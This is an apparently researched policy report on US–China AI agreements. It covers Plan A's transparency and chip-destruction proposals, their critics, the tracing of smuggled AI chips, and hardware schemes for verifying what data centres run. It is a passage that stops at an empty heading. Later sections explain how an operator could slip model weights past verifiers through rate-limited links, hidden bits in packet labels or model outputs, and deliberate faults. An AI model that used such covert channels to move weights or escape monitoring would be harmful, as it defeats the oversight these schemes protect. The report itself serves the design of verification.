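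WAICO's stated principles are general. CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions the purposes of the UN Charter and a people-centred approach to AI. These principles do not require members to limit their AI development, so WAICO currently looks more like an offer of partnership than a trade of technology for restraint.

Competition between the United States and China to help third states makes it harder for either to demand restraint in return, because a state that dislikes one supplier's conditions can turn to the other. Nuclear suppliers had the same problem until they agreed on common conditions. The United States and China would probably need a similar understanding before either could make its help conditional on restraint.

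### Plan A: open research and monitored chips

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, goes much further than any of these. It is a year-by-year scenario, which the group calls Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down together. The group, known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040.

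Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, set out its four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under these principles, governments should gain time by banning explosive AI-driven research, require developers to publish the research that continues, let other companies and countries catch up, and make the progress reversible in case the deal fails.

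Under the deal, both governments first tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and they trace existing chips through sales records. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, gives the team's estimate that this tracing could find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips then go to licensed data centres, which auditors from the other country can inspect.

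*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement by the same team, describes two kinds of data centre. Inference centres run approved models for customers, and only verified outputs may leave them. Research centres train new models and run experiments, and almost everything in them is public, including code, experimental results and the models' written reasoning. Anyone can buy computing time in a research centre and experiment on unfinished models. The weights and some of the training data stay in a database that no person can view directly. Plan A would therefore publish the methods but not the weights, although Chinese developers now publish many of theirs.

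The plan limits outgoing data from the research centres to about one megabyte per second to keep the weights inside. Users bid for this capacity, and a copy of everything they send out goes into a public database. At that speed a thief could copy out a one-terabyte model in less than 12 days, so the limit alone would not protect a model of today's size. The thief would also have to outbid everyone else and disguise the file in traffic that anyone could examine. Alexander writes that stealing weights over the network would take decades, which at this speed implies a model of more than 600 terabytes.

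The supplement compares this arrangement with three alternatives and gives the team's rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under the first three.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | New training runs? | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, and the public through redacted reports | Yes | About 47% |
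| Algorithmic security | People who may not leave the site or send information out | Yes | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No | Not applicable |

The team admits it has no security expertise. If its guesses are right, full publication gives away only 20 percentage points more than filtered transparency, because researchers would carry many of the ideas out in their heads anyway.

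Plan A recommends total transparency on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater concern than secret projects. Today, a government that wants to know whether a new training method is dangerous has to ask the company that profits from it. Under Plan A, academics and competitors could check the evidence. Plan A also predicts that companies will put less effort into finding better algorithms if their competitors will see them immediately. However, a reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a co-author, Romeo Dean, as conceding on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

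The two governments impose a shutdown for about six months in 2029. In the early 2030s they set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together, relying mainly on more chips rather than better algorithms. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on safety. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this offer a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because he thinks no other country could do much with AI by itself.

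If the deal breaks down, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each can destroy the other's without bloodshed. The chips can also require regular "continue" messages from the rival to keep running. According to 80,000 Hours, the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

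### The lead that Plan A gives up

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, objects that the plan closes the gap at America's expense. The American share of the world's AI compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and other countries' from 12% to 45%. America's compute advantage over China therefore falls from ten to one to less than two to one, and China also catches up on algorithms because they are public. If the deal broke down and neither side destroyed any data centres, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today.

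Davidson does not think this objection is decisive. He thinks Plan A lowers the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese domination, but he would like a version that preserved more of the present balance. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, takes a similar view in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. The researcher favours total transparency but accepts that it would wipe out very valuable company secrets and a large part of the American lead. The researcher expects governments to settle for outside audits.

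One of the paper's aims is to let others catch up. It argues that an AI monopoly would be dangerous whoever held it, and that having frontier companies in several countries would make a dictatorship less likely. It would protect the leader by having chips destroyed. Each country keeps its old chips in storage, so if the agreement broke down, the ratio would return to ten to one.

Davidson points out two problems with destroying data centres. It would not erase what China had learned about algorithms or chip-making, and it would be a poor choice for China if the United States cheated. Destroying both sides' data centres would take China from roughly half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much, whereas racing would keep it at roughly half. The rule that reassures the United States therefore gives China less reason to enforce the deal.

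The plan's growth in compute would make a breakdown more dangerous each year. Davidson cites the team's estimate that ten times as much compute makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. Under the plan, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so progress that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. He leans towards freezing the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly instead. The main drawbacks are that improvements in algorithms leak more easily to secret projects and may produce models whose reasoning is harder to read.

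Each side also needs a reason to sign. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that China would accept because its position is terrible and will look worse as AI improves and the United States stays ahead. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn is less sure, because China trails by perhaps eight months in AI but leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity, and may not believe that it needs such an invasive agreement. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind generally does. That is plausible, but it implies that the United States would have little reason to sign while it is far ahead, which is when it has the most to offer.

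1a3orn also complains that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The plan's author replied that a better procedure would be welcome, but even the loose version improves on the present situation. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that either government could keep its side of the deal. American data centres are privately owned, and Congress and the courts limit what a president can do with them, while China's system is poorly suited to openness and independent audits.

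These replies make a stronger case that sharing would benefit the world than that it would benefit the leading country. They should persuade an American president who fears AI itself more than a Chinese lead, but one who fears a Chinese lead more would be giving up the American lead for a promise of mutual destruction that China might not carry out. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States would also slow China. If he is right, the United States could try restraint before sharing any secrets.

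### Which offers keep both sides in the deal

A deal is more likely to last if the laggard still has something to receive and the leader still has reason to fear ending it. The table shows how well offers to the main rival meet these two conditions.

| Offer | Laggard's reason to keep complying | Leader's reason to keep giving |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The next payment | Fades as the gap widens |
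| Hosted access | Continued use | Fades as the gap widens |
| Chips or computing time | The next allocation, until it has enough chips of its own | Lasts while the laggard could still race |
| Safety methods | Weak, because the leader might share them anyway | Strong, because accidents harm both |
| Research results after a delay | The next release | Lasts, because the laggard stays close |
| Weights | Weak after delivery, unless newer weights will follow | Weak after delivery |
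| Joint project | Its share of future work | Weak if the leader thinks it could win alone |

Sharing research after a delay passes the test best, but the length of the delay is hard to set. Chinese developers are already only about half a year behind American ones without such a deal. A nine-month delay would therefore save them some research costs but bring them no closer to the leader. A three-month delay would be worth more to them, but it would halve the American lead, and a laggard only three months behind might prefer to race. Regular allocations of chips or computing time could make a longer delay acceptable, if they were small enough to leave the leader well ahead.

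Under Plan A, by contrast, research would be published immediately. China would lose a steady flow of results if it broke the agreement. But the United States would soon have little lead left to protect, so its compliance would depend on fear of AI and the threat to its data centres.

Hosted access and computing time are more suitable for third states. The leader mainly wants these states not to start frontier projects of their own, and does not need them to remain serious competitors. It would risk little by cutting off a small country that had no other supplier. But if that country could turn to China instead, Washington would have a reason to keep its promises.

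## Counting AI chips and finding hidden ones

Inspectors can count the chips a state needs to train or run models on a large scale because chips, unlike a model's weights, are physical objects. Working chips also draw power and give off heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of factories that make the most advanced AI chips at fewer than 20. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

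Other steps in production depend on even fewer companies. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also notes that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins this memory to the processor.

Koopmanschap and Barten separate three tasks: preventing the misuse of declared chips, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared existing chips. If the parties track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. The researchers expect this search to be the first task to fail as smaller clusters become dangerous, because a small site looks much like any other building.

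### Where a chip drops out of the records

An Nvidia chip usually begins at TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the processor and packages it with memory. The chip is then tested, sometimes in another country, before a company such as Supermicro builds it into a server. A distributor or cloud company buys the server and installs it in a data centre. Years later the owner may resell, repair or scrap it. Each handover produces an invoice, a serial number or a customs form, and people have found ways to falsify these records at almost every stage.

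A chip factory's customer may not be who it claims to be. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. If so, TSMC's records would have shown ordinary sales to those companies.

Smugglers can move chips across borders by claiming that they are being sent for testing. C4ADS, an American non-profit that analyses trade records, found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that had passed through countries including Vietnam, Malaysia and India between 2022 and 2025. Vietnam has testing plants, and some of the chips supposedly tested there continued to Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The customs entries for several valuable shipments omitted the weight and the cost of freight and insurance.

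In the largest known case, US prosecutors allege that a group including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that at least $510 million of them went on to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes how the group allegedly deceived auditors by using a hair dryer to peel serial-number stickers off real servers and sticking them on dummies. An inspector who only compared stickers with a list would not have detected the swap.

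Comparing records can also reveal missing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Subtracting one figure from the other, as nuclear inspectors do with nuclear material, leaves about 50,000 processors unaccounted for, though they may not have gone to China. Customs figures allow a similar check on whole countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

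A chip can also serve a Chinese developer without leaving its registered address. An investor quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) says that American rules restrict where chips go but not who uses them, so a customer in Shenzhen can legally log in to a data centre in Malaysia. A register of chip locations would also have to record who uses each chip.

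### Inventories, inspections and seals

Scher and Thiergart's simplest method needs no new technology. Each state registers its data centres that contain AI chips and the number of chips in each. Inspectors visit, pick serial numbers at random and check that those chips are there. Cameras and perimeter controls monitor for removals between visits. The owner updates the register whenever a chip changes hands.

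Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who check 60 chips have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1,000 are gone, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. Because of the trick with the stickers, they should also make each chip they check perform a task that a dummy could not.

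Seals make it harder to swap or open equipment between visits without being noticed. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites around the world, so the method is familiar. Seals don't prevent tampering, but a broken one shows that someone interfered with the equipment.

Sampling tests only what a state has declared. A government could declare one fully compliant data centre and hide another, as Iraq hid its uranium enrichment in the 1980s.

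Scher and Thiergart consider a register of chips highly feasible within a year, but Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) gives the same idea a low rating. Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes, considering technical difficulty, institutions, politics and time.

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
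|---|---|---|
| Database of open-source information | Public database of news, research, patents and shipping records | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Extra disclosures by developers, such as summaries of compute use | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

The inventory gets a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one. Scher and Thiergart rate it differently because they assume that governments already badly want an agreement. Both ratings are reasonable, since the list is easy to make but hard to get from a rival. Krawec also explains that the IAEA compares what states report with what its inspectors find and with information from other sources. An AI agreement could start with those other sources, because a public database requires nobody's permission.

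### Checking a chip's location remotely

Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay in a chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of the server, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100.

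The weak point is the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracts the key can have a small computer in Singapore reply in the chip's place while the chip works in China. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a capable state that has the chip. MIRI's *Summary* of their report repeated in 2026 that existing protections are not designed for such an attacker.

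Better-protected chips would take at least two years to develop, and replacing most of the world's stock would take more than a year after that. Scher and Thiergart think a separate security processor could be quicker. Engineers would mount it beside an existing chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if opened. They estimate that developing it would take one to two years, and producing and fitting the devices another year. Engineers would still need access to every chip, so this method cannot find hidden ones.

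Some detection depends on luck. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported that an Israeli security company, Lava, had found 32 banned chips through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. Lava could tell whose network the chips were on but not which building they were in. Nvidia had said it was working on a location tool but had not released it.

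### What satellites and power lines reveal

A large data centre has rows of cooling equipment, an electrical substation and a strong heat signature. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work if it only had to find sites with more than 50,000 chips. Otherwise, they think AI chips are too easy to hide among other computers.

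Part of the difference is that an observer can see a data centre without knowing what is in it. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and probably only a small fraction contain AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had used permits, company documents and satellite images to match just 15% of the world's frontier AI chips to particular sites. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency could do much better.

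Air pollution can also reveal very large sites. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument to measure pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis with about 770,000 AI chips and a power demand of nearly one gigawatt. The satellite could track the rise in emissions as the plant expanded. But a site needing 10 megawatts would burn about a hundredth as much gas, and one connected to the grid would have no plume of its own.

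Electricity records help to find sites like these. But a state could put chips in an old aluminium smelter, which already has the power lines and an ordinary reason to use a lot of electricity, so MIRI's researchers suggest that inspectors visit every smelter. Sellers can also check whether a buyer has enough power to run what it orders. The Bangkok company that allegedly bought the Supermicro servers lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data centre capacity they needed, and US officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans for growth are not a warning sign.

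A state might also try to hide data centers and their heat under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy such sites would be to detect, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build them on the scale needed to train frontier models.

A small secret data centre is easier to hide than the people it depends on. It needs technicians, cooling engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). The programme would be less effective inside China, where selling the banned chips is not a crime and anyone who exposed a state project would be at serious risk.

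### The chip rules in MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for combining these methods. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, and each could veto the coalition's decisions. The draft sets three limits on training.

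- No new training run may use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Models that existed before the agreement may receive no more than 10²³ operations of further training.

To make these limits enforceable, the draft covers any cluster of chips with more processing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same task or have fast enough connections. The threshold is this low because even 16 H100s could reach the banned level of training in about two years.

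Each state has 120 days to find all such clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors have watched them being destroyed. Private owners keep their property and can use it remotely for permitted work. Factories that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips, and states outside the agreement normally can't buy any.

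An appendix rates how useful each method would be for checking another state's declaration. The table shows some of these ratings, which are the researchers' judgments rather than test results.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain tracking | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Whistleblowers | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
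| Inspections | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Satellites and aircraft | Strong | Strong | Partial | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Strong | Strong | – | – | – |
| Tracking software on chips | – | – | – | Partial | Partial |

The appendix also gives a slower timetable than the treaty text. Under this timetable, the parties would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day ten and those above 100 by day 100, but would have two years to register the rest. A state could therefore miss the treaty's 120-day deadline without intending to cheat, and its rival would have to judge whether the delay was innocent.

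The draft's rating for supply-chain tracking looks too high for small clusters. Sales records can show that a distributor received 2,000 chips, but the smuggling cases suggest they often don't show where the chips went next.

Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a dangerous project that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need only about 1,100 in two years, and satellites could no longer reliably find it. This is one reason the draft also bans some research into better algorithms, although that ban is much harder to check than a chip count.

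### How many chips have already gone astray

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. First, it added up alleged cases of diversion, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then reduced the total for doubtful claims and increased it for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the quantity each might sell. The first method gave a middle estimate of 530,000 and the second gave 700,000. Both methods depend on guesses about what investigators missed, so the similarity of the results is limited evidence that they are accurate. For the first method, Epoch AI assumed that investigators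 had detected between 10% and 80% of the diversion.

Newer estimates are higher. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis put the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts in November 2026. SemiAnalysis did not give a chip count. If the figure covers the power for whole sites, at about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the total is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If it covers only the chips and all of them are Nvidia's newer B200s, the total is about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's figures treat a B200 as roughly two and a half H100s. Nvidia calls smuggling insignificant and says recent court cases involve less than 0.5% of its products, but court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors discovered.

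Chips made in China are a separate problem because their records begin inside the country. Huawei and Cambricon planned to make about 1.25 million AI chips in 2026. Even if each matched an H100, their total computing power would be less than that of the Google AI chips Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which Epoch AI put at 2 million H100-equivalents. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. Chinese output will probably grow, and Huawei says its next chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

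American inspectors would need access to China's chip factories to verify this output. The factories are currently too large and complex to hide, so China could more easily under-report what a known factory makes than build a secret one.

### The American location law

The Chip Security Act would make location checks part of US export policy. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill directs the Commerce Department to require location verification for advanced AI chips, requires manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, and orders a study of further safeguards.

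Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records, and the Senate later included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to keep the chip measure in the final text. As of 5 December 2026, Congress still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it before the measure could become law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

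The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location feature would give attackers a new way into the chips, including those that American allies rely on. The risk depends on the design, since a chip that only responds to a timing signal is less exposed to attack than one that accepts outside commands.

The law would help Washington more than it would help a treaty. It applies to American chips sold abroad, so China would learn nothing from it about chips in the United States, and it would not cover Huawei's chips. But it would fund technology that both sides could later use, and test it against real smugglers.

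### How much would stay uncounted

Public information is already enough to trace most of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, apparently measured in H100-equivalents, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming all the owners. The remaining 3.4 million, or 17%, belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments with access to sales records could identify many of these owners.

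Smuggling gives a better idea of how many chips would stay hidden after a serious effort to find them. Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025 is 1.4% to 8% of the 20.2 million. The SemiAnalysis figure gives a similar share. Quarterly sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if the total stock has kept pace, it reached roughly 45 million H100-equivalents by late 2026. Between 1.5 and 3.8 million smuggled H100-equivalents would then be 3% to 8% of the stock. Plan A's target of finding 98.5% of chips would leave 1.5% hidden, which is near the bottom of these ranges taken together.

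The uncounted share could be smaller, because the smugglers were hiding chips from Washington, not necessarily from Beijing. If the Chinese government wanted the agreement to work, it could offer an amnesty and declare most of the smuggled chips. The share could also be larger if either state set chips aside before signing. The United States could do this more easily than China, because it has many more chips and bought them legally.

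By a reasonable estimate, about 3% of the world's compute would therefore remain uncounted, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%. Most of this compute would probably be in chips that changed hands before tracking began and are spread over sites too small for satellites to find. To keep 660,000 H100-equivalents in sites of no more than 10,000 each, a state would need at least 66 sites, and every extra site adds people who might reveal the secret.

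Tracking new chips would quickly shrink the uncounted share of the world's compute, because the capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. But the number of hidden chips would fall only as they wore out or inspectors found them, and that number matters more to a rival than the share does. At the end of 2025, even 3% of the world's compute was 660,000 H100-equivalents, as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

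## Checking what declared chips are running

Inspectors can confirm that every declared chip is in its place and still not know what the chips are doing. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, train a banned model or run an approved model for a banned purpose. States that want to restrain each other therefore have to check both where the chips are and what they are running, but they won't let each other copy their models or read their customers' messages in the process.

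### Three claims to check

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives three examples of claims that the operator of a data centre might have to prove:

- these chips run only inference, not training;
- the model they serve is a particular one that has passed agreed tests;
- a training run follows the agreed code and data.

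Physical measurements might show whether chips are training a model or running one, because training and inference load the chips differently. To confirm which model is running, the verifier (the rival state, or inspectors acting for it) has to link the model's answers to one particular set of weights. Confirming a declared training run requires evidence that each new version of the weights follows from the last. Checking compliance with a ban on certain uses, such as help with biological weapons, requires even more, because a person or an automated system has to examine what users asked and what the model answered.

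A site that runs only inference could still do much of the work of training, because the attempts a model makes at tasks during post-training are inference.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for MIRI, Cankaya expects serious rules to need detailed evidence. For example, states might agree that developers must register every model during and after training, or that no model may run before approval, even inside the company that made it. The total number of operations in a training run is little evidence of compliance with either rule. Cankaya therefore wants a record that can identify every pass of data through a model, but asks readers whether this is too ambitious. A treaty with simpler rules could work with less detailed records.

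### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier has to confirm both that declared work matches the operator's description and obeys the rules, and that there is no undeclared work, whether on known chips or at hidden sites. The paper draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts to describe six layers of evidence. It considers only rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

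| Layer | Source of evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that AI chips keep of their own work | States may not trust the chips' suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Physical measurements, such as power use, compared with the declared work | The analysis has unsolved problems and probably needs separate trusted computers |
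| Whistleblowers | Staff who report violations | Results depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties find the results hard to confirm |

Baker and colleagues think that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses. If three layers each independently missed 30% of violations, only 2.7% would escape all three. Real layers would more often miss the same violations. For instance, an operator that got past the guards at a data centre might be able to interfere with both its taps and its sensors.

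The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, so states could begin using them soon. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress on a long list of problems.

### Sharing is easier to verify than restraint

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford report, examines which AI agreements states could verify. It assumes that verification will be hard because developers can spread training over many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. It then rates several kinds of agreement.

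| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
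| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

So if states traded technology for restraint, they could already check much of the sharing but not the restraint. A laggard can count the chips it receives, but the leader cannot yet confirm that the laggard is using them only for permitted work or has stopped training frontier models in its other data centres.

Better checks would make the offer more attractive. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. It could then let chips go to China or a third state on condition that they ran only permitted work.

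Harack and colleagues think it is possible to verify compliance with data-centre rules within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme they describe would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where computers could check confidential records. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on weapons and other mobile devices, because governments would resist close inspection of them.

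### From the cable to the verdict

Cankaya's draft is a complete design of this general kind, but it puts the confidential checking inside the operator's facility. It assumes the worst case, in which the operator is a government working with all its companies to cheat, and the verifier is another government and its companies trying to steal the operator's secrets.

The system depends on hashes. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, called a hash, that acts as a fingerprint. Changing even one bit of the data changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. An operator can therefore commit itself to a record by handing over its hash, without revealing the record.

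1. **Capture.** A customer's prompt enters a group of chips through a monitored cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A network tap hashes all the traffic in batches without interpreting it.
2. **Commitment.** The hashes go to the verifier. A glass splitter in the outgoing fibre also sends them to the operator, which recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The operator keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest explaining what each stretch of traffic was.
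3. **Challenge.** At any later time, the verifier chooses hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to an isolated computing environment, in effect a sealed room. The operator has to supply the matching data.
4. **Recomputation.** The room contains at least three small clusters of computers. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the declared work and tests the results against the rules.
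5. **Verdict.** The clusters compare their conclusions. If they agree, a minimal result leaves the room and goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, this could be just the list of hashes that the verifier asked about.

Cankaya's system uses three clusters because neither side can be sure of the other's chips. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing its chemistry during manufacture, without adding or moving any component. Even an electron microscope would almost certainly miss the change. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In Cankaya's system, both sides need to trust only simple physical parts they can inspect, such as splitters and enclosures.

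Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, and a state may have to use some that it does not trust. China, for example, might need American ones. The design lets such chips do the calculation without access to the result the operator claimed, and a small trusted device compares the two results. A sabotaged chip therefore can't fake a match.

A check can fail in three ways. If the operator can't produce data that fits the hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the declaration may be false, or there may be a technical fault. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. A dishonest verifier could still leak information by causing faults on purpose, sending out one bit with each. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

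Because the operator keeps its records, the verifier can examine them again when better software becomes available. An operator that cheats therefore has to fool today's checks and any developed while the records are kept.

### The gateway and its gaps

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the tap in more detail. The device sits where a data centre connects to the outside world. It hashes the traffic, removes messages hidden in the technical labels on each packet of data, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either.

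Some of the labels need random values, and a party that chose those values alone could hide information in them. The device therefore uses a digital coin flip, in which each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them.

Cankaya and colleagues had not built a demonstration device when they published their design, but they expect one to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that clean traffic at that speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

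The largest remaining gap is that an operator could hide information in the model's answers. If reruns tolerate small differences, each token can still carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the operator controls every answer, but it shows why exact reruns matter.

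Another limit is that a tap on the outside cable detects only results that leave the site, so the operator could do forbidden work and keep the results inside. To rule that out, the verifier would have to account for the chips' time, add taps on internal cables, measure power use or make the operator wipe its machines.

### Matching a served model to its weights

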